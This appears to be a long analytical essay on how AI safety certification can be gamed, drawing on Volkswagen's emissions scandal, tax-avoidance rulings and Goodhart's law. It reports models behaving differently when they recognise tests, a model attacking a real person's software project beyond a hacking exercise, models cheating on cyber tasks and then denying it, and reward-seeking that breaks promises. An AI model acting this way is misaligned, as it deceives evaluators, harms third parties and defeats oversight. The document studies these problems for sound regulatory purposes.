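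Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. Since 2024, the old policy had already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow.

They also relay Anthropic's argument that the old rule encouraged a different kind of gaming. If announcing that a model has crossed a threshold means a very expensive upgrade or a pause, a company that judges its own models has a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't quite reached it. A stricter rule can therefore make companies judge their models less honestly. This is a good argument against letting companies grade themselves under strict rules, but it supports bringing in another judge at least as well as it supports relaxing the rule.

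### Revision or gaming?

The timing of a change to a limit matters most. If a company raises its limit from 1 to 1.2 per cent the morning after a model scores 1.1 per cent, it has in effect chosen the limit to fit the model's score. Had it made the same change a year before testing the model, people could have argued about whether 1.2 per cent was sensible.

A correction to the test can have the same effect while looking like good science. Suppose a model complies with 22 of 2,000 requests. The developer rereads those 22, decides that four of the requests were harmless, and removes them. The rate falls to 18 out of 1,996, or 0.9 per cent, and the model passes. Even if all four corrections are right, the developer never reread the other 1,978 replies, some of which the grader may have wrongly marked as refusals. A fair revision would check the favourable results as carefully as the unfavourable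 ones.

The reason for the change also matters. A company has reason to revise a test if it finds that the test doesn't measure what it was supposed to. It may also have reason to revise the rule because the test is expensive to pass, but then it should say that it is accepting more risk, not that it has improved its methods.

On these criteria, the February change is a mixed case. Anthropic announced and explained it, and did not use it to claim that any model had passed the old standard. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a reason of the right kind, while the pressure from competitors is about commercial cost. Anthropic says it acted before reaching the higher levels, but also that some models had clearly approached its thresholds and that it couldn't be sure whether they had crossed them. This timing counts against the change, because Anthropic loosened the standard when it was already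 close to being constrained by it.

"Gaming" is probably still the wrong word, because nobody got a pass this way. The more serious complaint is about the promise in the old policy, which defined what counted as a dangerous level and also committed the company to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. Whoever writes a definition can revise it, provided people know which version is in force, but the point of a promise is to bind the speaker when keeping it becomes inconvenient. The escape clause made this promise weaker than many people believed, but Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let the misunderstanding continue.

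The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July, which makes five in under five months. Anthropic publishes the old versions alongside the current one, so outsiders can check which rule applied when the company released a particular model. Marked-up copies show what changed in versions 3.1 to 3.3, but none is listed for version 3.0, so anyone who wants to see exactly how Anthropic removed the pause has to compare that version with the previous one.

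## What if the model itself behaves differently under test?

A developer that trains on the test questions or submits whichever version happened to score highest does so deliberately. A score can also mislead because the model behaves differently when tested, even if nobody at the company intended that.

Volkswagen deliberately used software that recognised an emissions test, and an investigator could find it in the code. A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's replies score well. If tests differ consistently from ordinary use, training can produce a model that behaves differently under test, even though nobody intended it and nobody can find where in the model it happens.

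The car's computer also had no concept of a test and only compared sensor readings with a stored pattern. A model can write in its reasoning that it is probably in an evaluation and discuss what the evaluator might want. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) includes cases where the recognition shows up only in the model's internal activity. It uses "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. A model can have both, just as a driver can notice a police car when already under the speed limit.

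A model can be aware that it is being tested without deceiving anyone. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, separates this awareness from deliberately underperforming on a test and from pretending to be more cooperative than usual, though awareness makes both possible. Apollo Research (2026) similarly worries about systems that are both aware of evaluations and capable of deception.

### Replaying the July attack

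In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, after describing the stranger as a simulated part of the exercise.

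The institute and Anthropic both published investigations in October. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) restarted models from just before the malicious submission. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full record with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue with simulated internet responses or asked it about the maintainer.

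After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task with all 16 edits in place, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25. An evaluator who only asked questions would have thought much better of the model than one who watched it work.

Five other models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, also often continued an attack that, when asked, they described as harmful. The result depends somewhat on the question, because the gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared for three of them when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that did not attack.

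The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an authorised target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
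| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their reasons for not attacking differed. In Opus 5.5's reasoning, the reason was mostly that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

The model's behaviour also depends heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in about one run in 300 here, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that it took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in an earlier Anthropic simulation. The two tests count different things, but it would be unwise to treat either figure as the model's general attack rate.

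### Better training or better recognition?

Newer Claude models clearly did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

The institute says it can't tell whether the models behave differently under test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its conduct rather than its hacking skill, in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, but they had also been through later training, so comparing them with Mythos 5 cannot separate the effect of awareness from the effect of training. After reading transcripts by hand, Järviniemi and colleagues thought awareness might explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement.

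Anthropic presumably gives training more of the credit. It knows how it trained the models and the institute doesn't, but it is also assessing its own product. Even if awareness did lower the attack rate in these tests, that wouldn't prove that the newer models attack people in ordinary use.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. A model may attack more readily if it thinks the target is fake, but may hold back if it thinks someone is examining its conduct.

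That only partly excuses GPT-6 Astra, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person. The institute therefore advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. It also cites an OpenAI figure that models showed such awareness 0.76 per cent of the time in the company's internal traffic, where the work was real.

In December 2026 the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported a much higher rate of awareness. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure alone doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour, let alone deceived anyone.

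Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43 per cent, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5, but it measures something narrower. An automated investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores 6 or more, which means the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way those choices changed, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a safety evaluator needs to know the size of the effect more than how often the model noticed the test.

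Here is why the size matters. Let *a* be the share of requests that a model takes for a test, *r₁* its compliance rate on those, and *r₀* its rate on the rest. Then

score = *a* × *r₁* + (1 − *a*) × *r₀*.

Suppose that in the invented country's test the model recognises 1,920 of the 2,000 requests (96 per cent) as test requests. It complies with 10 of these (0.5 per cent) and with 4 of the other 80 (5 per cent). That makes 14 in total, so it passes with a score of 0.7 per cent. If the public's requests almost never look like a test, its compliance rate in use will be close to 5 per cent, about seven times its score. If the model complied at the same rate whether or not it recognised a request as a test, recognising every request would not make the score less accurate.

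An evaluator can't determine the true rate from those 80 requests. The sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 12 per cent, and the requests that didn't look like a test may also have been harder to refuse for some unrelated reason.

A better experiment changes the model's awareness of being tested and keeps the request the same. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. This is good evidence that awareness can improve a score, though it comes from earlier models and doesn't measure the effect in Mythos 5.2.

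### Learning what the grader wants

Training may encourage a model to do whatever it predicts will score well. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that follows the developer's intentions will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards.

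In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

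| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents always put the leadership at odds with the grader, because a model that read only about the grader might have assumed that the developers wanted the same thing. Following the grader would then have looked like obedience to the developers. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, such as users, and it correctly identified that party.

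In 14 other coding tests about harmless matters of style, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. The tendency to favor one of the other parties over another changed comparatively little.

This doesn't show that the released version of o3 behaves this way. The training run left out safety training and used only coding tasks, and the beliefs were artificial. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, because both earlier copies broke fewer promises than before they had read anything. Doing what a grader wants is also different from recognising a safety evaluation. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model could come to behave well mainly where it expects good marks, even if its developer was trying to build an honest one.

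The 9 per cent figure should worry a certification body. The later version nearly always keeps its promise when it believes that the grader rewards honesty, so an evaluator who saw only those runs would think well of it.

### Can a model cheat?

On Suits's view, cheats break the rules of a game they have entered. In the invented country, the developer enters the game. It applies for the clearance, agrees to the conditions and gets the right to sell, while the model gets nothing. Any cheating would therefore be the developer's, just as people blame the trainer when a trainer dopes a racehorse.

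Evaluators do talk about models cheating, though. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and that all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. The institute describes its cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitoring software may miss some cases.

"Cheating" is a reasonable word here, because a model was given a task with limits and went outside them. But cheating at a task is different from cheating at certification. A pupil who copies her neighbour's answers has cheated in the exam, and may also have raised her school's place in a league table. If she has never heard of the table, it would be strange to accuse her of gaming it.

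In Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, the company asks for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". A Claude model that behaved better under test would be breaking this rule. This regulative rule governs the model's conduct but doesn't make the model a party to anybody's certification scheme.

In 1980 Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, using the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. If that is right, a model can't accept an institution or betray one, and "the model realised it was in a test" is a figure of speech. Many philosophers think he was wrong. A hospital doesn't need to settle the question, because a rise in harmful replies from 0.5 to 5 per cent puts its patients at the same risk whether or not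 the model understands anything.

### Gaming without a cheat

A definition of gaming that requires a person who intends to mislead seems too narrow. Under that definition, a model trained in good faith never games its test, even though its score can be just as misleading as Volkswagen's emissions results.

But a misleading safety score doesn't by itself show that anyone gamed the test. Some people have normal blood pressure in the doctor's surgery and high blood pressure at home, and nobody accuses them of gaming the reading. Tests of models can also miss things for ordinary reasons. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued an attempt to sabotage research. In July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 was among the models that had broken into real systems. The institute's test was about a different kind of misbehaviour, so we need not suppose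 that the model had recognised it as a test.

A better criterion is why the model behaves well. It games a test to the extent that it behaves well *because* doing so earns good marks, and would behave worse if it predicted no marks or different ones. Gaming in this sense requires no intention. Training can produce it without anyone designing it, much as antibiotics produce resistant bacteria.

By this criterion, the patient isn't gaming anything. The later version of o3 comes close, because its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The institute's evidence doesn't settle the case of Opus 5.5, because its reasoning might mention the test even if it held back for another reason. Models can also meet the criterion to different degrees, so it is better suited to measuring their behavior than to accusing them of gaming.

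An accusation of dishonesty needs a person to accuse, and it depends mainly on what that person knew. Suppose a developer discovers before applying for clearance that its model complies ten times as often when it doesn't recognise a test, and says nothing. That developer is in much the same position as the one with the examiner-only filter, even though it never built a filter. A developer that looked for such an effect and found none has done nothing dishonest.

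### A pass that nobody lied for

Suppose everybody was honest, the developer disclosed all it knew, and the designated body followed its procedure. Suppose also that the model complied with 14 of 2,000 requests and classified 96 per cent of the 2,000 as tests.

This model is still cleared under a rule based only on the score, or on the body's finding about the score. Only a rule based on how the model behaves toward the public would deny it clearance from the start.

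A rule that requires an accurate application is harder to enforce when the model itself behaves differently under test. Volkswagen's applications left out a mode the company knew about, but a developer can't describe a mode it has never noticed, and there may be no separate component to list. If the form asks only for the weights, the system prompt and the filters, an honest developer can fill it in accurately, and the clearance remains valid.

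The answer changes if the developer must also state on the form that the model behaves the same way with customers. That statement would be honest but false. English law can let someone out of a contract they entered because of an honest false statement, and a country could treat clearances the same way. The clearance would then be voidable, and the developer could lose it without anyone proving fraud.

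Without such a statement, the pass is as valid as any other, though its justification may be very weak. A regulator could still order the developer to deal with the risk, as EU regulators can when a compliant system turns out to be dangerous. Once evaluators publish figures like 96 per cent, a developer submitting its next model will know that the score may not reflect how the model behaves in public use, and so will the body that clears it.

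## Which certification rules are harder to game?

The invented country's 1 per cent rule has let through a filter that runs only for the examiner, the luckiest of ten versions, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. The country could change what a model has to achieve, how the body tests it, what a clearance covers or how easily an official can withdraw one. It could also change who sets the standard and who applies it, but each of these six changes has drawbacks.

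### What tax courts do about loopholes

Tax authorities have much longer experience than AI regulators with people who meet the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. In 1928 an American taxpayer named Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a new company on 18 September, had the first company transfer the shares to it three days later, and dissolved it on 24 September. She received the shares and immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

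The tax code treated a "reorganization" favourably, and defined it as one company transferring assets to another under the same owners' control. Gregory's plan fitted that definition. The Second Circuit, a federal appeal court, still ruled against her in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), reasoning that facts can match the dictionary definition of every term in a statute and still not be what Congress meant to cover.

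In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision. It accepted that the new company was a valid corporation, but held that no reorganization had taken place, because the transfer had nothing to do with either company's business. In Searle's terms, Gregory had created the lower status, a corporation, but failed to get the higher one, a reorganization.

The court also disregarded her motive. People may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, so it asked whether what she did "was the thing which the statute intended". A certification rule that worked this way would not require proof that anyone meant to cheat. It could exclude a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, even if its developer trained it in good faith.

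In *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), the House of Lords considered a subtler trick. A farming company with a taxable gain of £187,977 bought a ready-made scheme that created two assets, one of which would lose value as the other gained it. The company wanted to claim the loss and hoped the gain would be exempt. Such a scheme left the taxpayer where it had started, apart from the fees. Lord Wilberforce reasoned that even if every step was genuine, a court could consider the steps together when the parties had planned them as a single operation. In a later case, *Inland Revenue v Burmah Oil Co Ltd*, the court summed up the principle by saying that a loss that comes and goes within one pre-planned operation is not the kind of loss the legislation deals with.

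This reasoning would help with the developer that privately tests ten versions and submits the luckiest. With ten independent versions at a true rate of 1.2 per cent, it had an 86 per cent chance that at least one would pass. If the body treats the ten tests as one operation and pools the 20,000 replies, that chance falls to less than half of 1 per cent. But pooling would be unfair to a developer that made ten versions to fix faults, since its early failures would count against the finished product. Someone therefore has to decide whether the developer was fixing faults or looking for a lucky result.

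Purposive rules are less predictable. More than forty years after *Ramsay*, the UK Supreme Court split over when and how the *Ramsay* principle applies. *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, concludes that the decision leaves the law unclear, although the same court had earlier called the principle well settled.

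A second objection is that a law may not have a single purpose. Critics of the *Gregory* ruling argue that the wording of the tax code is a compromise between people who disagree about what should be taxed. Similarly, one legislator may have voted for the 1 per cent limit to keep nerve-agent recipes away from the public, and another to give developers a number they could plan around.

In tax cases, most of this uncertainty falls on the taxpayer who designed or bought the scheme. In AI certification it would also fall on hospitals that had nothing to do with the trick. So it seems better to keep the score as the condition for clearance, but let the body refuse or withdraw clearance if a product reached its score in a way that won't carry over to public use. A hospital can then rely on the register, and the developer bears the uncertainty. A developer unsure whether its English-only filter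 is acceptable could ask the body in advance, as taxpayers in many countries can ask for a ruling before a transaction.

### Taking the emissions test onto the road

After the Volkswagen scandal, Europe kept its limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for new diesel cars but changed the test. Cars already had to meet the limit in a laboratory, and the Real Driving Emissions rules added a drive on public roads with portable measuring equipment on board.

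The road test had a looser limit than the laboratory test. According to ICCT (2016), a report from the research nonprofit that had commissioned the American road study, the road test was for monitoring only from January 2016. From September 2017, new models had to stay within 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams, and this was due to tighten to 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, in January 2020.

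Emissions still fell sharply. Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues followed cars around Slovenia in 2011, 2017 and 2023 and sampled their exhaust plumes (*On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, 2025). Median NOx from diesel cars was 86 per cent lower in models approved with road tests than in the last generation approved without them, down from about 7 grams per kilogram of fuel to about 1. The legal limit had tightened several times under the earlier standards, but the dirtiest quarter of diesels had shown no significant improvement. The samples were small, with 122 diesel cars and light vans of all ages in 2023, and a typical chase lasted about 90 seconds.

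Larger datasets support the same conclusion. Farren, Knoll and colleagues (2025), in *Highly Disaggregated Particulate and Gaseous Vehicle Emission Factors and Ambient Concentration Apportionment*, measured more than 27,500 passing vehicles in Milan and found uniformly low NOx from diesel cars approved under the on-road testing rules. Yang, Rushton and Tate, in *Detected or not?*, analysed 359,502 roadside readings from six European campaigns. In some campaigns, the newest diesels emitted so little NOx that the instruments could barely distinguish it from background noise.

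*Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* reports less favourable results from Edinburgh and Glasgow. Measurements there in October 2021 showed an average fall of 60 per cent, but most of the newer cars still exceeded the limit.

The road test doesn't explain the whole fall, because Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test at about the same time and manufacturers had just watched Volkswagen pay billions. But the fall of 60 to 86 per cent came under the same legal limit, which is strong evidence that changing the test achieved something that tightening the limit had not.

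The new tests have gaps too. Trucks also have to pass tests on the road, and DieselNet's *ICCT study analyzes real world NOx performance of Euro VI-D trucks* reports that their NOx in towns was about four times the average over the whole test. The rules did not capture cold starts and slow driving well. In Milan, Farren and colleagues found that Ford's newest diesel cars emitted about a third as many particles as other makers' cars but almost three times as much NOx. They suggest that Ford may have reduced particles by accepting higher NOx. Similarly, a certification body that measures only harmful replies could end up certifying models that rarely give dangerous recipes but deceive their users more often.

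### Testing a model without telling anyone

Ježek Brecelj and colleagues point out that roadside measurement works without the driver's knowledge, so neither the manufacturer nor the owner can interfere with it. The closest equivalent for AI is for a tester to open an ordinary account and send requests as a customer would.

This would catch the examiner-only filter with few requests, since the unfiltered model complies with about 7 per cent of harmful requests. If the body sends 100 undisclosed requests and treats four or more harmful replies as an alarm, it will catch the developer about 93 times in 100. A model with a true compliance rate of 0.7 per cent will set off the alarm about once in 180 such tests.

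The law would have to protect the testers, because developers close the accounts of people who keep asking about nerve agents. Closing accounts is also a safeguard, so a tester whose account is closed after five requests has found evidence in the developer's favour. The method stops working once the developer can identify the testers' accounts.

Testing from an undisclosed account does not help if the model can recognise a test from the wording of the request. Testers can write more natural requests, but the public is the surest source of them. After release, the certifying body could take a random sample of the harmful requests that people actually sent and count how often the model complied. If a model passed because it recognised the test but complies with 5 per cent of real harmful requests, a sample of 2,000 will contain about 100 harmful replies.

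Monitoring after release has serious drawbacks. It requires somebody to read private conversations, and because the developer holds the records, inspectors need to draw the sample themselves. It also finds a dangerous model only once the public is using it, so it can't replace testing before release.

Incident reports intrude less on users. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law for the most advanced models, expects many governments to want both safety testing before release and reports of serious harm afterwards. Such reports are useful for events like a break-in at a company, where the victim will complain. They are less useful when a model gives someone a working recipe for a nerve agent, because that person is unlikely to report it.

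### What a certificate should cover

A clearance in the invented country currently records only that the model has passed. A narrower clearance might cover version 3.1 of the model until 1 December 2027, provided that it runs with filter B or a stricter filter, is used only to answer questions from hospital staff, and has no permission to send emails or run commands.

The narrower wording stops the developer from using one score to sell products that nobody tested, though it doesn't make the score itself more trustworthy. If the developer switches off filter B or connects the model to the hospital's email, the clearance no longer covers the product, and no official has to revoke it. The US government used the same reasoning about Volkswagen's certificates.

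An expiry date deals with tests that go out of date as attackers find new ways past safeguards and test questions leak into training data. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so their newest products would usually need a new clearance before the old one expired. The date would matter more for a model in a hospital booking system that nobody has updated for years.

The certificate should also list events that reopen the review before that date, such as new weights, a weaker filter, a new tool, a serious incident, or an undisclosed test with a much worse result than the official one. Inspectors can check most of these without much argument. A clause such as "a material increase in risk" would cover more cases, but developers would find it harder to predict when it applied, a trade-off also found in tax law.

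Narrow certificates also require more evaluations. A developer that releases five versions a year in three configurations needs 15, and an overworked certification body may start approving them without careful review. The body can save some work by approving planned changes in advance or by writing certificates that cover a range of products, such as those with "filter B or a stricter one".

Narrowing the certificate is different from narrowing the duty to have one, which can make certification easier to avoid. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. If the duty applies only to models that make decisions, for example, a developer can avoid it by saying that its model only gives advice.

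### Suspension and appeal

The incentive to game a certification is strongest when nobody can undo the result. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million diesel vehicles whose emissions suggest a prohibited device are still on the road in Europe and the UK. No court has examined most of these vehicles. The report cites a forecast that excess NOx from vehicles with suspected defeat devices will cause 205,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2050.

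AI regulators have an advantage here when a developer runs a model on its own servers, because the developer can change or withdraw it for every customer within hours. They don't have this advantage once people have downloaded the model's weights.

A rule can also limit what a pass proves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early draft of California's bill that would have given certified developers civil immunity. That immunity would have protected a developer that gamed its certificate, even if the gaming later came out in court. Under the enacted law, a pass is only evidence, so injured people can rebut it with better evidence.

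Easy suspension would hurt honest developers, though. If the body sends its 100 undisclosed requests every week, a model with a true rate of 0.7 per cent has roughly a one in four chance of triggering at least one alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger test, and only a bad result on that test should lead to suspension. The developer should be able to appeal to someone other than the officials who ordered the suspension. The body could also stop new sales at once but give hospitals time to find a replacement.

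A clearance that the certification body can withdraw is less useful to everyone, including honest developers. A hospital that might lose access to its model next month will want a backup, and a developer may not bother to apply for a voluntary certificate that offers so little security. The body therefore has reason to publish the grounds for suspension in advance and keep them few.

### Who sets the standard and who applies it

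Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside experts can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

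Because these centres don't depend on AI developers for money, they have no stake in whether a particular model gets the label. But they would be less independent of the government. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate them, they already work under its contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. They could catch an honest technical error but might hesitate to challenge a decision the department strongly wanted.

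The NSA's tests are also classified. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that people can't easily contest decisions they can't see. But secrecy also keeps developers from training on the test questions. An ordinary certification body could get most of that benefit by keeping only the questions secret and publishing the limit, the marking guide and the reasons for each decision. For cyber weapons, even publishing the limit may reveal too much.

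California's SB 813 focuses on keeping auditors independent of the companies they examine. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, the state agency must consider whether an auditor is free of the company's control and has no operational or management dependence on it. The auditor may accept payment at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. When deciding whether to suspend an auditor, the agency must consider conflicts of interest and false statements in the auditor's application or reports.

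These rules would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient auditor next year. The invented country could prevent that by assigning examiners at random and paying them from fees collected from all applicants. Developers could then no longer choose an examiner who knows their kind of system well.

California also came close to separating the two roles. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft had a state commission write the standards and separate auditors apply them. Legislators dropped the commission in August 2026. Under the final law, each prospective auditor proposes the benchmarks and methods it would use and the agency decides whether to designate it, so an auditor can end up applying a test it chose.

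The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to this part of the bill. It wrote to the bill's author that methods for auditing AI are still developing. The bill did not require auditors to have minimum experience or independently validated methods, yet a state designation, the group wrote, "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public".

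The Alliance's argument is good, even though its members have an interest in avoiding audits, and it fits Searle's account closely. California would be granting the status of designated auditor, Searle's Y, before anyone had agreed on what should count as one, his X. The Alliance's alternative is weaker. It wants companies to rely on risk management programmes and impact assessments, which they could carry out themselves and game at least as easily as audits. The state could instead make early designations short and limit each one to the methods that the auditor has shown to work.

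### Accepted tests and good tests

Certification can fail even when it is widely accepted. Every EU country recognised the approvals based on Europe's laboratory test for diesels, and millions of buyers relied on them. But TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) notes that for a long time, on-road NOx emissions from new generations of diesel cars rose while the limits tightened.

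Acceptance gives a pass its legal and commercial force, but it can't make the test measure the right thing. If 1,000 hospitals recognise the invented country's clearance instead of ten, the examiner-only filter protects the public no better. Wider acceptance of a poor test also increases the reward for gaming it, because the clearance is worth far more to the developer.

A good test can also fail because its results don't affect approval. ICCT (2014) published on-road results for 15 modern diesel cars, from 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. Nearly all the European data came from members of the European Commission's working group on road testing. The people writing the new rules therefore had good evidence a year before the Volkswagen scandal, but no manufacturer lost its approval because of a bad result on the road.

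That was still true during the monitoring period, when a car could go on sale even if it emitted several times the limit on the road, but from September 2017 the same car would have failed.

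## Does Searle's account explain more than test validity and incentives do?

Europe got cleaner diesel cars by testing them on the road and, from 2017, refusing to approve new models that failed. An engineer would call the road test better measurement, and an economist would call the threat of refusal a better incentive. Neither would need to mention Searle's status functions or constitutive rules. If measurement and incentives explain everything worth knowing about a pass obtained by gaming the test, Searle's account adds nothing.

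### Gaming as bad measurement

A psychologist who wants to measure anxiety has to pick something observable, such as answers to a questionnaire, and then argue that the answers reflect anxiety. Psychologists call a hidden attribute like anxiety a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support claims about the construct.

The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's view that the issue arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that has no operational definition. In the invented country, the test defines the score but not safety, so somebody has to show that a low score is evidence of safety.

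That evidence can take several forms. The requests should cover the dangers that matter. The score should agree with other tests of the same thing and predict what happens after release, and it should not track something else, such as how well the model recognises examiners. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of its target.

Samuel Messick, another American psychologist, argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take, not to the test alone. He described two main faults. A test can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, as an English-only test does when customers also write in Portuguese, or its scores can reflect something outside the construct, as they do when a filter runs only for the examiner. His scheme covers both tricks without using Searle's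 idea of status.

Two large reviews suggest that AI benchmarks are weak in this respect even when nobody games them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covers 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences and coded by a team of 29 experts. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so roughly 59 per cent of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Only 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

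In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 benchmarks devoted to safety. Of these, 170 tested only for risks that their designers already knew about, and 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures. They also describe how a set of prompts stands in for safety, and a number then stands in for the model's replies.

One remedy, which Searle's theory does not provide, is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. These rates look similar, but hateful requests are more common, so the estimated harmful replies come to about 10 per million queries for self-harm and 70 per million for hate.

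### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is looser because it leaves out the relation between two quantities and states a tendency as a rule.

Let *s* be a model's test score and *t* the rate at which it complies with the public's harmful requests. While nothing much depends on the test, evaluators can learn the average *t* for each score:

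E[*t* | *s*] = *f*(*s*).

Once a low score is worth money, developers train and select models for it, and the relation changes:

E[*t* | *s*, pressure] = *g*(*s*).

Suppose that models scoring 0.7 per cent used to comply with 0.8 per cent of the public's harmful requests, and now comply with 3 per cent. An evaluator who still relies on *f* will underestimate the compliance rate almost fourfold. This can happen without cheating, since it is enough to pick whichever of ten versions happens to score lowest. The error can be avoided, because *g* can stay close to *f* if the easiest way to get a low score is to make the model refuse dangerous requests from everybody.

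Gaming a safety evaluation breaks the link between the result and the safety it should show, so it looks like an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. Yu and colleagues cite the law for this reason.

But people can also game a rule when every measurement is right. Searle mentions the Homestead Act of 1862, under which an American could acquire 160 acres by living on the land and farming it for five years. The law was meant to create small family farms, but relatives applied for adjacent plots and ended up with one large farm. An inspector could have measured every plot and checked every date without finding a mistake.

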